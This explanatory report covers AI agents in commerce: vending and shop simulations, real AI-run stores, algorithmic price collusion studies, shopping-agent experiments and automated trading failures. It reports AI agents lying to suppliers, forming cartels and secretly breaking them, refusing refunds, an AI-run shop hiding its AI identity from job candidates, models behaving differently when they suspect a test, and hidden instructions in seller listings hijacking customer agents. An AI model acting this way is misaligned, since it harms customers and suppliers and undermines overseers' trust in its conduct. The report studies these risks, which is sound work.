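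Claude Opus 5 rarely gave refunds, paying customers a total of $8.54 across six competitive games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The same model noted at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in a June test, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

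These agents also cheated one another. In a July game where every machine bought drinks at $1.50, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements during the tests, and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that it once kept a rival unaware of a broken deal for a week.

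Developers can apparently remove one of these habits without removing the others. Opus 5 joined price agreements in every game. Opus 5.5 considered them about thirty times and turned them all down, but it still lied to suppliers.

### Which of these acts would a real market punish?

Repeated dealing keeps a seller honest only if cheating loses more future profit than it gains today. Vending-Bench weakens this incentive in two ways. The agent knows that the business ends after a year and only the final balance counts, so in the last weeks it has little future profit to protect. Andon Labs also lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but not the seller's reputation. If customers buy just as much from a machine that cheats them, the agent loses no sales by refusing refunds.

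A real market would add some penalties, but only for acts that somebody can notice.

| Act | Who could notice? | Likely response in a real market |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a refund for an expired snack | The customer, immediately | Stop buying there, or dispute the card charge |
| Inventing another supplier's quote | The supplier, if it asks for proof | Usually none |
| Promising a supplier exclusive custom, then buying elsewhere | The supplier, when the orders don't come | Withdraw the discount from later orders |
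| Keeping a duplicate shipment | The supplier, if it compares deliveries with payments | Demand payment, and perhaps stop supplying |
| Agreeing a minimum price with rivals | Hardly anyone, since customers see only the prices | Buy less, or find a seller outside the agreement |
| Secretly undercutting that agreement | The rivals, from the lower price | Cut their own prices |

Refusing a refund is the easiest act to detect, but it may still go unpunished. Suppose a refund costs $2 and a regular customer is worth $15 in future profit. Cheating a regular who then leaves saves $2 and loses $15. But if only one complaint in ten comes from a regular, refusing every refund saves $2 per complaint and loses an average of $1.50 in future profit. In Klein and Leffler's model, the other buyers would hear about it and leave too, but people passing a vending machine rarely know what happened to the last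 customer. A shop with online reviews would risk losing more customers.

The invented quotes are harder to deter, because a supplier that gives a discount still makes the sale and may never learn that the competing offer did not exist. It could ask to see an invoice, but that takes time and could annoy an honest buyer. Some people would call inventing quotes ordinary haggling, especially since the simulated suppliers also try to exploit the agent. Andon Labs counts made-up facts as lies, so an agent that asks for $1.00 is negotiating, but one that falsely claims to pay $1.00 already is lying. If many agents told such lies, suppliers would presumably stop believing any quote without proof, and honest buyers would lose a useful way to bargain.

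The false promise of loyalty worked because the agent left before the supplier could respond. The supplier would eventually have noticed that the agent was not ordering 500 units a month, but by then it could withdraw the discount on only one more order. An agent that can find new suppliers at almost no cost can repeat this many times if the suppliers don't share information.

Customers may even gain when agents cheat each other. Someone who paid $2.14 instead of $2.15 saved a cent, and a price war could have saved them more. When a cartel member breaks its promise, the market punishes it through the other members, which helps keep prices high.

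Losses can also weaken the incentive to behave well. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. When a business was losing money, the pressure to recover it could change which tools the agent chose and how often it used them. The tools' options for recovering money were often harmful, including activities on the dark web. The researchers had made those options available, so the result does not show how often a real business would find them. But it suggests that an agent's conduct in profitable months is a poor guide to what it will do when its business is about to fail.

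### Do agents behave differently in a simulation?

A model that suspects it is playing a game may treat lying as part of the game, yet be honest when running a real shop. The simulations would then exaggerate the danger. But a model may also behave better when it suspects a test, and then the simulations would understate the danger.

Some evidence suggests that a model's honesty depends on the setting. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and within days Andon Labs published its account of invented quotes and broken agreements. TechFeed attributes the gap to different testing methods. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reproduces Andon Labs' summary of its tests, which describes the model as "Scared of getting caught". If that is why Opus 4.8 was honest, it might be less honest where it expected nobody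 to check.

Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, is not reassured that a model might know it is in a simulation. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. A model that lies only when it thinks it is in a simulation could still lie to a real supplier if it mistakes the supplier's emails for part of one.

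One case of concealment involved real people rather than simulated ones. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. This omission is milder than inventing a price list, but the motive was similar.

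Comparing the real shops with the simulated ones does not settle the question, because Project Vend used older models than any in the table of balances above. An agent that gives away tungsten cubes may be honest with customers simply because it isn't trying very hard to profit from them.

Large simulated profits do not carry over easily to the real world either. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* showed early results from a contest in which AI models invent businesses and run them for real customers. All 15 businesses listed had lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Together they had made 12 sales, and ten had sold nothing. They were all far short of the $1 million in Suleyman's test, and they lost money without customers needing to catch any cheating.

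### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened Luna's shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. SFist (2026), a local news site, reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave the agent access to its corporate credit card and told it to create a shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. It chose the products, hired staff and commissioned a mural, but forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day. The local television station KTVU reports in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders said was unlikely.

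The founders were right. According to Slashdot's summary, the shop had no customers when a journalist visited in September and was losing money fast. Michael Schäfer also reported losses that month in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, though the employees were content.

Andon Labs' other real businesses have brought in some revenue, which is not the same as profit. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists more than $14,000 in sales from seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona runs a café that has taken in 44,000 Swedish kronor, according to Distill Intelligence, a news tracker. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode.

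Andon Labs bears the losses from Luna's mistakes. It holds the shop's lease and credit card, employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). This protects workers who might otherwise lose wages when the agent misjudges the stock, but it also means that an empty shop puts no direct pressure on the agent. In Project Vend, too, the experiment's backers took the losses, while employees got tungsten at low prices.

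The owner decides whether losses matter, and Andon Labs has reasons to accept them. Its founders opened Andon Market without expecting the shop to be lucrative, and they learn from its failures. Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. A bad week there can produce more publicity than a good one, so the company might reasonably keep paying for a shop that an ordinary retailer would close.

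Human oversight of daily decisions is also limited. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes problems it cannot solve to "the Board". People were more involved in August, when Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

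Anthropic responded to Claudius's losses by changing its tools and procedures, and the shop improved. Andon Labs could do the same for Luna, replace the model, or close Luna's shop. Luna was still in charge when a KQED producer visited for the December report *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

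## Does competition between AI agents protect customers?

Being able to leave a seller does little for a customer unless another seller offers a better deal. Some agents in Vending-Bench removed that alternative by emailing their rivals and agreeing on prices. Pricing programs can produce the same result without exchanging messages. Agents that shop for customers also often don't look for a better deal.

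### Price cuts and price wars

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply. Suppose the market has 100 potential customers a day. If each seller picks its best price given what the others charge, all four end up at about $1.33 and earn about $8 a day each. A single company that owned all four would charge about $2.05 and earn $20 a day from each.

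Four separate sellers would find it hard to keep their prices at $2.05. One of them could cut its price to $1.50, take customers from the rest and earn $34, leaving each rival with $8. Every seller has the same incentive to cut its price, and customers benefit when sellers do so.

A seller is less tempted to undercut its rivals if they can retaliate. The price cut earned the seller an extra $14 for one day. If every seller then drops its price to $1.33, it earns $8 a day instead of $20, so a price war of just two days costs it more than it gained. In Klein and Leffler's theory, the prospect of future profit keeps a seller honest with its customers. Here it discourages the seller from undercutting its competitors, so customers pay higher prices.

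Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Antitrust law generally targets agreements, so sellers who do this merely by watching each other usually break no law.

### Programs that learn to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn tacit collusion by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Two programs sold competing products, and each chose one of 15 prices in each period. Each remembered only the two prices from the period before, so it could face 225 situations. It kept a table of 3,375 numbers, which estimated the present and future profit from charging each price in each situation.

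After each period, each program updated one estimate in its table. In the main experiment, the new estimate was 85% of the old one plus 15% of the latest evidence. That evidence was the profit the program had just earned plus 0.95 times its highest estimate for the situation it now faced. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

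Prices settled well above the competitive level and usually below the monopoly level. The programs captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they experimented.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So once a pair's behavior had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In the most common case, both programs had been charging about 1.78, when the cost was 1 and the competitive price about 1.47. The other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Most price wars ended after five to seven periods, and prices returned to their earlier level. The original cut left the program that made it 3% to 4% worse off on average, and was unprofitable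 in more than 95% of cases.

Two more tests support this explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and they charged close to the competitive price. Programs that put little weight on future profit also earned little more than competitive sellers would.

Trading programs can collude too. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning programs with private information about the value of an asset. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information, so the programs earn more if they all hold back, and they learned to do so. In some markets they punished any program that traded heavily. In markets where luck mattered more, a few early losses led the programs to abandon aggressive trading before they had tried it often enough to learn that it was profitable. A regulator looking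 for punishments would miss this second kind of collusion, because it doesn't depend on threats.

Calvano and colleagues were cautious about applying their result to real shops. At one typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted a few minutes. Training them in advance only partly removed this delay. When the researchers matched trained programs with new rivals, the extra profit fell from 85% of the monopolist's to about 20%, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

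### Language models skip the training

A language model is trained on text about pricing before it sets any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on GPT-4 into nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent prices and its own sales, and its own earlier notes. Neither was told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. Prices still rose above the competitive level.

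Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects. Agents instructed not to take actions that undermine profitability earned total profits close to a monopolist's. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more charged less, about 1.69 on average, but this was still well above 1.47.

The agents' notes suggest that they feared price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the run. The agent charged substantially more than it had the first time, so the notes were affecting its prices.

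In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. A shopkeeper could set up such an agent in good faith without knowing it would price this way. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

### Different programs and more rivals

Sceptics of these experiments reasonably object that real sellers use different software, see different data and often face more than one rival. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these conditions using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model.

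| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares mainly about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One agent on a larger model and one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
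| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An impatient seller gains more from cutting its price today. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell whether a price cut by the rival reduced its sales, so it can't punish cuts reliably. A Q-learning program doesn't detect the signals in a language model's prices. But a difference in model size hardly helped customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

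Customers may not be much better protected when sellers use AI models from different developers either. Lee tested cheap models from four developers in the four-seller market described above. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra monopoly profit, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Only the market with one agent from each developer was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

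In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, and the Claude and DeepSeek agents earned more by charging a few cents less. A regulator that punished only the seller who raised the price would therefore miss the sellers who profited most.

Experiments with people once suggested that tacit collusion is common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Keppo and colleagues' results fit a weaker version of this pattern, but the results from Lee's four Claude agents don't fit it at all. The number of sellers needed to protect customers seems to depend on which models the sellers use. But Lee set the models to reason as little as possible, so the differences between developers may not hold for their stronger models.

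### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as much more frequent adjustments.

Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did, by 28% in the 2020 version of the study. If the software had merely been better at predicting what drivers would pay, the stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition. The increase also took about a year to appear, which would fit with the programs needing time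 to learn.

However, frequent repricing can raise prices in other ways. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that every seller's prices can rise when one has faster pricing technology than the rest. Nobody has examined the internal workings of the German programs, so the evidence for collusion there is indirect.

### RealPage and the new state laws

The US government has had more success against programs that connect competitors directly. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, and prosecutors said the software helped them compete less and charge more, according to ProPublica. Landlords who share an adviser can coordinate rents without having to learn each other's habits over thousands of periods.

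The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on November 24, 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* says the settlement sets separate limits on the data used to train the software and the data used to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models only on lease data at least 12 months old and may not model areas smaller than a state, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). RealPage must also change features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices. The Justice Department also required a court-appointed monitor.

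Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, and that the terms would last at most seven years unless a court extended them. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that landlords can fix prices with public data too. The laboratory results support this objection, since Calvano's programs had access only to each other's posted prices. Old data would make it harder for landlords to notice a rival's discount, but many rents are advertised online, where rivals can see them.

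New York and California have gone further. In October 2025, New York banned software that gathers rents and lease terms from several landlords and recommends rents to them, even if the information is public. That month, California passed a law that covers every industry and took effect in January 2026. It bars competitors from using a shared pricing program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bars anyone from coercing a business into adopting such a program's recommended price. People who sue under California's antitrust law also no longer need to allege facts that rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

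Both laws target shared programs, so two shops that each run their own agent and have no agreement with each other could probably still arrive at high prices legally.

A ban on all pricing software would also have drawbacks. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports evidence that such software can make rents fall faster in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to undercut each other when they expect high demand.

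### Agents that shop for customers

Shahidi and colleagues expected agents that compare every offer to send more business to better sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, tested whether agents do this in a simulation where up to 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. For example, a customer might want certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent would search for restaurants, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one. It would gain the value of the meal minus the price if the order met every requirement, and lose the price if it didn't.

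When a perfect search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Ordinary search made the task harder, but the leading models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of seating.

The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying a second sooner than from cutting its prices.

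Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Some customer agents were also easy to manipulate. The researchers had restaurants invent awards and reviews, warn of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest restaurant. But Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some tests, so an agent that resists manipulation may still choose poorly for its customer.

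These were 2025 models in a market without repeat customers, so bad restaurants had no reputation to lose. Developers could probably reduce the preference for first offers by making agents wait for several offers before paying. Sellers will adapt too. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learned, without any agreement, to exploit shopping agents' biases in ways that harmed customers.

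### Unequal bargaining

An agent can also cost its user money by bargaining badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and people exchanged the actual goods.

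Anthropic also ran three versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

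The employees with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as just as fair as others rated theirs, and of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. In a shop with posted prices, someone who bargains badly pays the same as everyone else. When agents negotiate each price privately, competition between agent providers would help people who get worse deals only if they could find out.

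### Agents that hold prices down

Buyers' agents could also collude by refusing to pay more than some maximum. Fish and colleagues tested a simple version of this, in which two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below that value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. Each earned only 0.6% when the instructions instead stressed that higher bids win more often.

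Purchasing agents that openly agreed on a maximum price would be on weaker legal ground than the bidders, who sent each other no messages. In 1948 the US Supreme Court held that sugar refiners could not agree on what they paid beet farmers, even though the victims were sellers. A price cap might not help shoppers either. If large companies' agents used one against small suppliers, some suppliers would earn too little to stay in business, and the rest could then charge more.

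### What makes competition work

Customers are safest when new sellers can enter easily. Adding a seller that came and went at random disrupted collusion more than any other change Calvano and colleagues made to the market. The programs' extra profit fell below 60% of the monopolist's, and price cuts were often profitable. A newcomer also has few customers to lose in a price war, so it has more reason to start one.

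Instructions not to collude are less dependable. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that forbidding collusion in the agents' prompts did not reduce it, but an outside system that enforced the rules did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the result probably varies with the model and the wording. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can check a seller's claims by demanding a copy of its pricing program and testing it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager.

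Public prices let a customer's agent find the cheapest shop, but they also let sellers' agents spot a price cut and punish it within minutes. Private offers should make punishment harder, because a seller can give one customer a discount without its rivals finding out. Customers would benefit only if their agents asked several sellers and waited for the answers, which most of the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not do.

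## Do trading losses stop a faulty program in time?

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied changed their behaviour when it cost them money, but a faulty program may keep losing money until somebody switches it off. Programs have placed orders on stock exchanges for decades, and some have lost their owners' money faster than staff could find the cause.

### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2012. One of its programs, SMARS, took orders from Knight's other systems, split them up where necessary and sent them to exchanges. On the morning of August 1, 2012, it received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of orders in response. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, traces the fault to code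 that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

The old code, called Power Peg, also filled orders in pieces. It counted the shares already traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of SMARS and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange service and reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Orders that reached that server started Power Peg, which no longer had the count and so kept trading after the orders were complete.

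Knight had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but that account collected shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which one was responsible. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and began to run there too.

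In about 45 minutes, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, but it could not know the full loss until it had closed them, so the loss was a poor warning signal.

The size of Knight's positions would have been a much faster warning than its losses. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second.

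The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Five days after the error, a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for securities convertible into nearly three-quarters of its shares. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. The $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule Knight had broken, was small by comparison.

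Knight therefore had a strong financial reason to check its software, but it had no rule requiring a second technician to look at the servers. It had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved, but according to the SEC it did not broadly consider whether its other programs could send mistaken orders.

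Knight's owners bore most of the damage in 2012, but other traders bore some of it too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. Some people who traded that morning got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### The Flash Crash

A program with no fault in its code set off a much wider disturbance on May 6, 2010. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, according to the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash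 Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

Trading volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If nervous traders passed 50,000 contracts among themselves, it would try to sell 4,500, even if nobody wanted to keep the contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. it sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell rapidly.

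Many of the early buyers were intermediaries, firms that buy and sell all day and try to hold very little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade in the contract for that day and the three before it. The intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company was trying to sell.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the holdings of the 16 most active intermediaries, the high-frequency traders, responded to price changes during the crash in the same way as on the earlier days, although their share of trading fell to 29% from the usual 34%. This differs from the common explanation that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly leaving the market. They bought as prices fell, up to about their usual maximum, and then quickly sold some 2,000 contracts, which coincided with a further drop in prices. The less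 active intermediaries changed their trading pattern but kept what they had bought until the worst was over. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning.

The intermediaries were limiting their own losses, which is what market discipline should encourage. But because they all had small limits, the price had to fall a long way to attract other buyers.

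At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which was six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to recover. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the pause could have given buyers time to respond. Many potential buyers were also using programs, which can place orders in much less than five seconds.

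Individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a price drops to a certain level, and these now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades but not those closer to the 2:40 price, so an investor whose shares sold at half price bore the loss. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

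An investor who sold at half price had never dealt with the fund company and could not have refused its orders. The company probably got poor prices for some of its contracts, but it did not pay for other investors' losses on their shares. Even if it had watched its own losses closely, it would have had too little reason to slow down. Knight, by contrast, paid for most of the damage from its mistake but couldn't react in time.

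### Limits, halts and kill functions

Regulators have responded to both problems with rules that stop orders or trading before anyone has added up the losses.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset amount of credit or capital. The systems must also catch orders that duplicate earlier ones or have an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify annually that these controls comply with the rule.

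This rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and concluded that it met the rule, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had a cap that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had.

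Exchanges can limit or stop trading without knowing whose program is at fault. SIFMA (2020), a trade association for US banks and brokers, describes the price bands introduced for individual shares after the Flash Crash. A share with a 5% band that has averaged $50 over the past five minutes can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands are wider for some shares, and they double near the start and end of the trading day, when prices normally move more. Circuit breakers stop trading across the whole US stock market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

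The European Union also requires a kill function. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately on every exchange it uses. Knight's engineers spent most of an hour looking for the fault while SMARS stayed connected, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Disconnecting SMARS would also have held up genuine customer orders, so an engineer without instructions might have hesitated.

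| Safeguard | When does it act? | What can it miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Before an order leaves the broker | Many small orders, unless the limit covers their total |
| Price band | When one share's price moves too far in a few minutes | Mistaken trades at prices inside the band |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | When the S&P 500 has fallen 7% | A crash in a few shares |
| Kill function | When a person or a monitoring program uses it | Trades already completed |

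Halts harm people who did nothing wrong. Someone who urgently needs to sell has to wait, and a price that falls sharply because of real bad news takes longer to reach its new level. A pre-trade limit does less harm to others because it mainly affects the firm sending the orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of May 2, 2022, an error at Citigroup's London business tested most of these safeguards. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the trade and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the program prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

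The trader did check the total before going ahead, but the figure the trader looked at was wrong, according to PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The figure should have been the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software multiplied the units by −1 instead and displayed −58 million. The trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

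A window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode all of them. One near the bottom should have shown that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but because of the missing price it showed only that the software couldn't calculate the value.

The controls that did not depend on the trader's attention worked better. The UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the amounts in its *Final Notice* (2024). Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the mistaken basket. The trader confirmed the other $196 billion, and Citigroup's trading program then blocked seven more orders, leaving $189 billion. The program divided this into small pieces to sell over the day, but its own controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while it was doing so. Citigroup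 sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket.

The sales still cost Citigroup $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first ones. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk did not. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error.

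Human monitoring failed almost completely. The team that normally watched the program's orders was on leave, and a colleague covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. Other staff were searching the news to find out why prices were falling. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, while checking a colleague's work in a risk report. The report should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices, but it showed a rapidly growing bet of $800 million on falling prices. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order.

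As at Knight, the position revealed the error before the loss did. The $48 million loss was also too small to threaten a bank of Citigroup's size. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, more than the mistake had cost. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor.

### Language models with trading accounts

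Since 2025 several companies have let language models trade with real money. The best-known contest is Nof1's Alpha Arena, in which the models trade without human intervention and anyone can see their profits and losses, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four, from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI, lost between 42% and 59% of their money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

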